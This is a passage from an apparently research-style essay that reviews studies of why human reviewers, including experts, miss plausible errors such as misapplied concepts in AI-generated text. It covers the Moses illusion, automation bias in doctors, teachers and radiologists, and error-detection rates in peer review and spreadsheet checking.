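The illusion disappears if the question is about Nixon instead of Moses. When Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name, people missed it more often when it was closer in meaning to the right one. People also miss a wrong name more often when it sounds like the right one, for example when the two have the same number of syllables or the same first vowel.

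The closest parallel to "concentration" is an error in which the right and wrong terms share a word. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked people questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first stepped onto the moon. People usually accepted the questions as valid, although they knew Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. The surname fits the moon landing, and the first name is easy to miss.

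"Market concentration" and "customer concentration" overlap even more. Both are business measures based on percentages, and an analyst may shorten either to "concentration", which removes the only word that distinguishes them. Readers are therefore more likely to miss a mix-up between these two than an obviously misplaced term, such as a description of the jar market as "highly soluble".

The parallel is limited because a reader needs only one fact to catch the Louis Armstrong error, but has to recall what market concentration measures and then check whether the evidence is of that kind to catch the jar error. That extra work might make the jar error harder to notice, but it might also lead people to read more slowly than they would read a trivia question.

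Other kinds of error also resemble the correct version. An invented reference with a plausible author and journal resembles a real one, and 62% resembles 60%. Partial matching predicts that a casual reader will miss these errors too. The difference appears only when the reader starts checking, because they can look up a reference or a figure but have nothing to look up for a misapplied concept.

### Easy reading and judged truth

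Psychologists have separately studied whether people believe a statement more readily when it is easy to process, a property they call fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that low fluency also made people less likely to fall for the Moses illusion.

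Such findings suggest that harder reading makes people more careful, but that idea has not held up well elsewhere. A well-known experiment found that people solved more trick maths problems when the print was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. This does not refute Song and Schwarz, because maths problems are not semantic illusions, but it makes their result a weak basis for advising reviewers to print reports in a hard-to-read typeface, for example.

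Print that is easy to read is also different from fluent prose, and evidence about fluent prose is more relevant here. *Plausibility as Failure* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted a model's answers more when they were worded with certainty, and also when they were longer, even if the longer ones were less accurate.

Closeness in meaning between the misused term and the correct one is a better explanation than fluency for why a reader would miss a misapplied concept in particular. A model writes its true and false sentences in the same polished style, so fluency should make readers more willing to accept all of them. Readers would then catch fewer errors of every kind and also wrongly flag fewer correct sentences.

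### Near misses in legal categories

The most direct test with AI output is an experiment on reporting illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social network and asked 450 people living in Germany to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German law.

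Each participant saw twelve posts, two of them illegal. A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision the AI suggested, with a short reason. The rest saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

The wrong advice came in three kinds. For a post inciting hatred against refugees, a near miss would be "public incitement to crime", an overbroad category "insult", and an out-of-scope category "forgery of data". All three are real offences that the AI applied to a post they did not fit, so the near miss is a good example of a fluent category error.

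When the advice was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against. When the advice was right, the figures were 87% and 82%.

Sekwenz and colleagues compare the kinds of error by odds, the chance of a correct choice divided by the chance of a wrong one. Among people who saw a single suggestion, the odds of a correct choice were 2.7 times as high after an overbroad suggestion as after a near miss, and 10.3 times as high after an out-of-scope one. The table converts these ratios to approximate percentages using the size of each group. Only the bottom row contains published figures.

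| Wrong category | Correct after a single suggestion | Correct after arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |
| All three | 46% | 74% |

Each estimate comes from only 44 to 54 people, and the gap between near misses and overbroad categories is the less certain of the two. Still, the closer the wrong category was to the right one, the more often it misled people who saw only that suggestion. This overall pattern is clear and matches the trivia experiments.

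The other column shows that near misses did far less damage when people could see the arguments for several offences side by side, even though the researchers gave the wrong offence the stronger arguments. This suggests that a close match is less convincing next to a better one. However, the two displays also differed in whether the AI recommended an answer, so part of the gap may come from people deferring to the AI.

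The experiment cannot distinguish participants who overlooked the error from those who did not know the law. The participants came from a general survey panel, and the researchers measured their legal knowledge only by asking them to rate it. Someone who chose "public incitement to crime" may never have known how it differs from incitement to hatred. In the Moses experiments, by contrast, researchers checked that people knew the right name.

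Participants also wrote out their reasons for each report, and two trained raters scored this reasoning on qualities such as depth and coverage of the legal elements. When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, but the reasoning scores did not reliably fall. A moderator who received these reports could not have relied on weak reasoning to identify the ones with the wrong category.

### Evaluators who match keywords

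*Plausibility as Failure* describes how people judged whole answers from chatbots. In three rounds during 2025, three evaluators rated or annotated answers to questions about news events, everyday problems and things that did not exist. Two analysts judged the same answers and then looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments.

The analysts concluded that the evaluators often matched keywords or skimmed instead of checking the answers. An answer that mentioned the expected country or institution seemed to be about the right thing, even when it connected them wrongly. This closely resembles partial matching, but applies to whole answers instead of single words.

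For example, the chatbot Le Chat was asked to plan a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. It suggested blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would usually be over by mid-May. The festivals were on topic but useless for that trip, and the evaluators rarely reported misplaced material of this kind. In another case, Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, then listed changes as if there were something to compare. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

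The evaluators also confused two of the scoring criteria, correctness and depth, and tended to give better scores to longer answers with more references, whether or not the references were relevant. A high correctness score could therefore mean only that an answer looked thorough.

This is weak evidence about how often reviewers miss errors. All the evaluators and analysts belonged to the research team, and they reported being overwhelmed by the workload. Nobody planted a known number of errors, so a detection rate can't be calculated. The analysts inferred keyword matching from scores and comments, and they did not test it, for example by removing the familiar names from an answer. But the participants were academics who knew the purpose of the study and still missed errors.

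### Failures that users do not mention

If misapplied concepts give few warning signs, we would expect users to often carry on without objecting. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and classified 63% as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those conversations. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

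The most relevant failure here is the "confidence trap", in which the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without challenge. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reproduces this definition, which covers both invented facts and misapplied concepts. Potts and Sudhof do not separate the two.

A user's silence is poor evidence that they missed an error, because someone who spots a mistake and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who believes the answer. In 63% of the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, the user wrote only one message. When they looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures without an overt sign fell from 79% to 50%. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly.

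Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the old messages. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were again invisible. We can learn little about readers from that invisible share, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

The labels are also limited because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them from short lists of signals, such as a user expressing frustration, without rereading the conversations. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94% of the failure labels when both worked this way, but on only 86% when both read only the conversations. Even when the models agree, they can both be wrong. The 79% is best read as a warning that companies that count complaints will miss most failures, whether or not users noticed them.

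### Readers who know the subject

The strongest reason to doubt that a misused term reads as correct is that someone who works with the term every day may notice the error. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, all the scientists noticed places where a model had misinterpreted their papers. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, and they suggest this is because many of those users are experts whose work is easy to check. Ease of checking may matter more than expertise, since beginners can also see that something is wrong when a program crashes.

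In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested expertise more directly by asking graduate students in biology and history to look for errors while answering questions in both subjects. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?", when they were searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later.

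But expertise did not remove the illusion, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the wrong words. The students can hardly have skipped an underlined word, so some of them must have read it without comparing it with what they knew. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by shortcuts, which usually work. This suggests that a specialist will not automatically notice a misused term.

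Specialists may still be better at noticing errors in concepts than in trivia, because their training includes routines for applying concepts. An economist who assesses mergers starts by asking which firms compete in the market. On reading that the bottle-cap market has an index of 5,200, the economist would look for the competitors' shares and find only a list of customers. A historian has no such routine for checking a claim about the forty-niners and has to happen to remember that they were looking for gold. The advantage would depend on the economist carrying out the routine, which is less likely when the claim about the market is a passing remark in a paragraph about prices.

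## Automation bias in expert review

Automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine, could reduce the protection that expertise gives. An economist, for example, may be less likely to ask which firms compete in the bottle-cap market when the claim about it comes from a machine. Researchers have looked for this bias in doctors, teachers, pathologists and radiologists, and their results seem at first to conflict.

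### Two kinds of mistake

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. An error of commission is adopting a system's wrong output without evaluating it, and an error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it.

An investor who acts on the jar report's claim that the market is highly concentrated makes an error of commission. Suppose the investor first runs the report through a program that highlights doubtful statements, and it highlights a revenue figure with two digits swapped but not the claim about the market. The investor makes an error of omission by correcting the figure and approving everything else.

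Omission matters here because checking tools find some kinds of error more easily than others. In the study by Gull and colleagues, the best AI judge flagged 87% of the planted arithmetic errors and 37% of the misstated rules. A reviewer who looked only at what it flagged would miss the rest, however well they understood the subject.

A reviewer can accept a wrong statement without being biased. Suppose a reviewer working alone would get 15 of 100 statements wrong, and a model gets five wrong. The reviewer would end up with ten fewer errors by accepting everything the model writes. Reviewers show automation bias when they check less than the model's track record and the consequences of an error would justify.

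The record also has to come from the same kind of work the reviewer is deciding whether to trust. A reviewer who has checked forty figures in a model's reports and found them all correct has good reason to trust the next figure. But those checks are poor evidence about the model's use of concepts, since a report can have correct figures throughout and still misuse "concentration" on every page. Reviewers can easily extend trust too far because fluent category errors often appear among accurate figures.

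### Attention and rare errors

The best-known theory of automation bias comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They link the bias to complacency, a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, and so partly on where people direct their attention, not just on how they weigh evidence.

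A machine that is usually right seems to need little attention, so a busy reviewer has good reason to spend time elsewhere. The reviewer also gets no signal after missing an error, so a missed error builds trust in the machine as much as a correct statement does.

Rare errors are the hardest to stay alert for because checking so seldom finds one. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes per statement and catches half of all errors. If one statement in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every 40 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 13 hours, and may check for a full working day without finding any. In trivia experiments by Bottoms and colleagues, people caught wrong terms less often when such terms were rarer, which fits this account.

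Better models can leave fewer errors undetected even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If prevalence fell from one in ten statements to one in 200 and the detection rate fell from 50% to 25%, missed errors per 1,000 statements would drop from 50 to about four. But each remaining error would be more likely to get through, and the reviewer would have had less practice at finding it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The experiments they reviewed are older than today's language models, whose advice comes with reasons that a person can read and criticise.

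### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

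Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

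These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include doctors who never saw its advice. The group given flawed advice also received sound advice on three of the six cases. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap on those was about 28 points. But some doctors may have spotted an error and stopped trusting the sound advice too, which would spread the loss over all six cases.

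However, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, describes two groups that both receive AI advice, so no group worked without it. When doctors in the flawed-advice group got a wrong recommendation, they also missed the sound one that the other group received.

Separating them requires knowing how well the doctors would have done unaided. Suppose that, on the three cases with planted errors, doctors score 85% with sound advice and 57% with flawed advice. The 28-point gap divides as follows, depending on the unaided score.

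| Score without AI (assumed) | Loss of good advice | Harm from bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 23 points |
| 70% | 15 points | 13 points |
| 60% | 25 points | 3 points |

An earlier trial did include doctors working without AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their performance, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. If sound advice helped the doctors in Pakistan just as little, most of the gap between their groups was harm from bad advice. But the two trials used different doctors and cases, and people with 20 hours of training may benefit more from good advice.

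The trial also can't show whether the training worked, because every participant had it. The result is consistent with the view that training does not prevent automation bias, but untrained doctors might have done worse.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

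This fits the attention account, because the doctors did better when something showed them where to look. But a red light is also evidence that the advice is wrong, so it may have changed their opinion without making them more attentive. Wrong advice might also get a green light if all three models made the same mistake, and a doctor who relied on that light would make an error of omission.

### Teachers with wrong scores

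The doctors knew their advice came from an AI, so their trial could not show whether they would have trusted a colleague just as much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by telling some teachers that a wrong score came from a colleague and others that the same score came from an AI system. Each of the 1,339 teachers, all in Greece, saw a student's work and the score, 5 out of 10, and then gave their own score.

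A list showed whether each of the student's five answers was right or wrong, so the fair score was easy to calculate. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four right answers, and 2 in the lenient version, with one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either case. The table shows how far the teachers' own scores were from the fair score on average.

| Version | Fair score | Distance with human label | Distance with AI label |
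|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points (22%) in the harsh version. In the lenient version, it had no statistically significant effect.

That does not mean the teachers were good at correcting lenient scores, because under both labels their own scores were further from the fair one in the lenient version than in the harsh one. The label may still have had an effect in the lenient version. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, which includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, a separate analysis of both versions together found a significant difference between them.

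In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that teachers see a strict AI as competent but do not extend the same trust to a lenient one. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the difference in scores. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own score, so a teacher who had left a low score in place might have rated the grader highly to justify it. The paper also describes the ratings inconsistently. According to one passage, teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, but according to another, the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh one.

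Much of the error did not depend on the AI label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score were off by 1.38 points on average, though they only had to count the right answers. The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points. Part of the 1.38 may be anchoring, the pull of the first number a person sees, but every teacher saw a suggested score, so we cannot tell from this experiment how large that part was.

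It also cannot distinguish teachers who missed the mistake from those who noticed it and compromised. A teacher who raised the 5 to a 7 may have counted four right answers but hesitated to overrule the original grader so completely. In a spot check, both kinds of reviewer would understate the errors. Telling them to read more carefully would help only those who missed the mistake.

The AI label had a clear effect in the harsh version among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as a warning that early adopters may be the least likely to catch an AI's errors. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because some of these groups' confidence intervals overlap with those of their comparison groups.

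### Experts who gave AI less weight

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. The researchers used a working AI system that made its own mistakes and was accurate on only about half of the images.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11%, and conclude that the experts were generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them.

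The 7% understates how often experts abandon a correct judgement when the AI is wrong, because its denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the line in 140 assessments, and the experts were initially right in 100 of those. The 38 reversals would then mean that the experts abandoned 38% of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong.

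The figure could instead overstate the AI's effect, because some reversals may be due to chance. People who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give 23% and then 28%, with or without AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. With ten seconds per image, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But when experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, they were wrong more often than right, so whether the AI helped depends partly on the measure.

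Harmful reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in each condition, but time pressure raised their average error from 19 to 28 points. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to be confident about the size of that increase. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Even so, seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did.

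The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, and they did better when the AI was very confident but worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

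This example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose pneumonia and no pneumonia are equally likely before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also arrives at 4 to 1. If the two had independent evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4, or 16 to 1 (94%). But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

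A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI half weight multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4, which brings them to 8 to 1, or 89%. This is still too large a move, even though the radiologist has given the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in their model, underweighting alone could not make AI assistance harmful, and the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice.

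The same thing can happen when someone reviews a report. A reader who sees that one supermarket chain provides 60% of a company's revenue may vaguely sense that the market is concentrated. If the model's next sentence describes the market as concentrated, the reader may take that as confirmation, although the reader's impression and the model's claim both come from the same irrelevant figure.

### Why the results differ

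The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The trial in Pakistan compared flawed advice with sound advice, and the teacher experiment compared two labels on the same score. Rosbach and colleagues compared the experts with their own earlier judgements, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. An expert can give a good system too little weight on average and still follow some of its worst advice, so the radiologists' automation neglect does not contradict the doctors' losses.

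It may also matter whether people see an AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both clinicians and laypeople in one study deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The pathologists had judged every image for themselves two weeks before they saw the AI's estimate, which may have helped them resist it. The teachers saw the suggested score before giving their own.

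A reviewer of an AI-written report is usually in the teachers' position, because the model has already chosen the concepts and drawn the conclusion. To judge independently, the reviewer would have to look at the company's accounts and the list of competitors before opening the report. Spot checks rarely leave time for that, and a reviewer who skips it may look mainly for evidence that supports the report's conclusion.

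The form of the advice could be another reason. The radiologists and pathologists received numbers, while the doctors in Pakistan received written recommendations. NEJM Clinician calls plausible but wrong text of this kind a "fluency trap". A written argument gives readers more to check than a bare number, but it also gives them reasons to agree. None of these four studies presented the same wrong advice in both forms, so the size of this effect is unknown.

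Ease of checking is a less convincing explanation. The teachers had the easiest task, with every answer already marked, yet their scores still fell well short of the fair score. They also had little at stake, since the student was part of a survey and their reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. A teacher grading a real pupil might take more care, or might take less if tired and with many more papers to grade.

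### How the evidence bears on misapplied concepts

Of the four studies, only the trial in Pakistan is likely to have included misapplied concepts. A wrong diagnosis attributes a real disease to a patient who doesn't have it, much as the jar report calls a market "concentrated" when it isn't. But a recommendation can also be wrong because it misstates a fact or proposes the wrong test, and the doctors' scores combine the effects of all the planted errors.

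The planted error in the teachers' study was a wrong total, which is closer to an arithmetic slip than to a category error. The pathologists and radiologists faced real errors in an AI's estimates of a percentage or a probability. The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, in which an AI suggested the wrong offence for illegal posts, comes closer to testing category errors than any of these, but its participants were not experts.

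The argument's third premise is that reviewers find fluent category errors less often than other errors. None of the four studies compared detection rates for different kinds of error, so none supports the premise directly. Deference to a machine should make reviewers miss more errors of every kind. The teacher experiment gives some reason to doubt the premise. If experts leave about half of a mistake in place when they could correct it by counting, wrong figures may survive ordinary review nearly as often as misapplied concepts do.

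Automation bias could still affect misapplied concepts more than wrong figures. Reviewers may wrongly trust a model's use of concepts because its figures have been right, or they may rely on a checking tool that flags wrong sums more reliably than misused terms. Researchers could test this directly by planting wrong figures and misapplied concepts in the same reports and giving them to specialists, some with a checking tool and some without. If the tool raised the detection rate for figures but lowered it for concepts, that would be clear evidence that reviewers miss errors because the tool doesn't flag them.

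## How many errors professional reviewers find

The third premise is that reviewers find fluent category errors less often than other errors. Testing it requires detection rates, which researchers have measured for people reviewing medical papers, spreadsheets and an AI's ratings. The reviewers usually missed more than half of the errors, but only some of the studies show which kinds they missed most.

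### Planting errors and re-examining finished work

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are to find, so they can calculate a detection rate. But choosing the errors themselves weakens the method. An error edited into a sound paper may be cruder than one an author actually believed. Researchers also need errors that everyone will accept as errors, so they tend to avoid those that only a specialist could confirm, as is often the case with misapplied concepts.

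The other approach is to re-examine work that has already passed review. This finds real errors that the original reviewers missed or let through. But nobody knows how many errors those reviewers removed, so the detection rate cannot be calculated, and the mix of remaining errors can mislead. Suppose some drafts contain 100 wrong figures and 20 misapplied concepts, and reviewers remove 80 of the figures and 10 of the concepts. An auditor who finds the remaining 20 wrong figures and 10 misapplied concepts might conclude that the reviewers were worse at finding wrong figures, although they found 80% of them and only 50% of the misapplied concepts. Auditors can also count only the errors they recognise.

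### Medical journals

Before publishing a paper, a journal asks peer reviewers, who are researchers in the same field, to look for faults. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding who wrote the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the study, and its results were not significantly different either, so the low rate probably isn't a side effect of taking part in an experiment.

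For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, published the same year, Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about an invented trial of a migraine treatment and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. Reviewers for an emergency medicine journal returned 203 reviews and found about a third of the major errors.

The largest of these studies is *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). The researchers sent three papers, one after another, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor methodological errors.

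| Paper | Serious errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | about 3 | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The *BMJ* reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and they still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

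Reviewers also differed widely from one another. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and the number of major errors each found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Either some reviewers were much better or more careful than others, or finding one error led people to look harder for the next.

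#### Which errors the reviewers noticed

Baxt and colleagues report that 68% of their reviewers did not realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. An unsupported conclusion is close to a fluent category error, because it can come from misapplying a concept, such as calling a correlation an effect. But a conclusion can also be unsupported for other reasons, such as contradicting the figures. The 32% of reviewers who noticed the problem are about the same share as noticed the average major error, so on this evidence reviewers were bad at spotting an unsupported conclusion, but no worse than at spotting other serious faults.

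Reviewers detected biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three of the *BMJ* papers. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. If a paper calls a trial randomised but describes a method that lets something other than chance decide the assignment, it names a concept correctly but applies it to something that doesn't fit. Under a simple version of the third premise, such an error would be among those that reviewers detect least often.

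The likely explanation is that medical reviewers are taught to check how a trial assigned its patients. They do this routinely, just as the economist asks which firms compete in a market before accepting that it is concentrated. The paper also contains the information they need. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, and judging context probably requires knowledge from outside the paper. The bottle-cap report is similarly hard to check because the company's accounts don't list its nineteen competitors.

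Many reviewers missed even biased randomisation. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. In the emergency medicine study too, reviewers who wanted to accept the paper had found the fewest errors. A reviewer may therefore approve a paper only because they missed its problems.

A reviewer's opinion of the result can also affect how many errors they find. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Some received a trial report with a positive finding, and others received the same report with a finding of no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical.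 An investor who already hopes to buy the jar company might likewise miss errors in an encouraging report.

#### Errors that only need comparing

Reviewers sometimes miss even errors that they could expose by comparing two passages, so having nothing to look up may not fully explain why misapplied concepts are hard to find. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial, finding about two each.

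That rate is far lower than the 25 to 33% for the planted errors of method, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Readers in all of these studies found about two or three serious errors each, whether the text contained eight or 39. People may stop after reporting a handful of problems, in which case a text with more errors will produce a lower detection rate whatever the type of error.

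The figures measure the errors reviewers wrote down, and some reviewers may have noticed more. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven others. However, the reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if many had stopped once they had grounds to reject.

#### Training

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned their reviewers to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after the second stage began, so the researchers could test whether any benefit lasted. They found that the effects of training were small.

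Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of a systematic review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors (36%), while untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30%). These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers. This is apparently the *BMJ* trial, so they don't independently confirm its results. Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty.

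Averages like these could hide a larger effect on some kinds of error. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* followed undergraduates who learned peer review in a one-semester English writing course. By the end they were better at finding surface problems and wrongly flagged far fewer correct passages, but they had not improved at finding problems with the text as a whole. The study covered faults of writing, not analysis, but if people who check analysis learn in the same way, training would widen the gap between how often they catch slips and how often they catch misapplied concepts.

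### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets make it easier to separate mechanical slips, such as typing 62 instead of 60, from errors of logic. Dividing one customer's payments by a company's revenue in a column headed "market share" is an error of logic, even though every cell in that column will calculate correctly.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 information systems students to inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups reported 83%. The groups found no new errors in their meetings and only pooled what their members had already found. One group failed to report an error that a member had already found. Students working alone also overestimated how well they had done.

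If all eight errors had been equally easy to find, the groups should have reported about 95% of them. An individual would have had a 37% chance of missing any one error, so three people working separately would all have missed it only 0.37³, or 5%, of the time. The groups fell short because some errors were hard for nearly everyone. The figures would fit, for example, if individuals found six of the errors 80% of the time and the other two only 12% of the time. Differences in skill between students don't explain the shortfall if the groups were formed at random, because a weak inspector is as likely to be grouped with strong ones as with weak ones.

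Panko reports that the group phase helped most with types of error that were especially hard to find. So a second reader is most useful for the errors a first reader usually misses, though three readers together will still miss many of them.

Panko's later paper, *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (2006), compares several kinds of checking. He writes that people catch 75 to 90% of spelling errors and a much smaller share of more complex errors. Programmers inspecting code individually find about 40% of defects. These figures support the view that mechanical slips are easier to find than errors of logic, but they come from different people doing different work. For example, someone checking a page for spelling knows exactly what to look for and doesn't need to know what the page is about.

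Professional knowledge seems to help only a little. *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) tested people with and without accounting qualifications on accounting errors and on "device errors", or mistakes in using the spreadsheet itself. According to Panko, participants in this and a later study found about half of the planted errors. Certified accountants found slightly more than the others. People with experience of building spreadsheets worked faster but found almost exactly the same share as those without it.

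Time mattered more. The students who had to keep working for 45 minutes found 63% of the errors. Panko let another group stop when they felt they had done all they could, and they found 52% in an average of 32 minutes. Feeling finished was a poor sign that no errors remained. The original study did not report this comparison, and the students may not have been randomly assigned to the two groups, but the result agrees with studies of real software projects in which faster inspections found fewer defects.

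### Experts checking an AI's ratings

The medical reviewers and the spreadsheet inspectors checked human work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, topic coverage and whether the vocabulary suits the intended student. The system also gives reasons for its scores.

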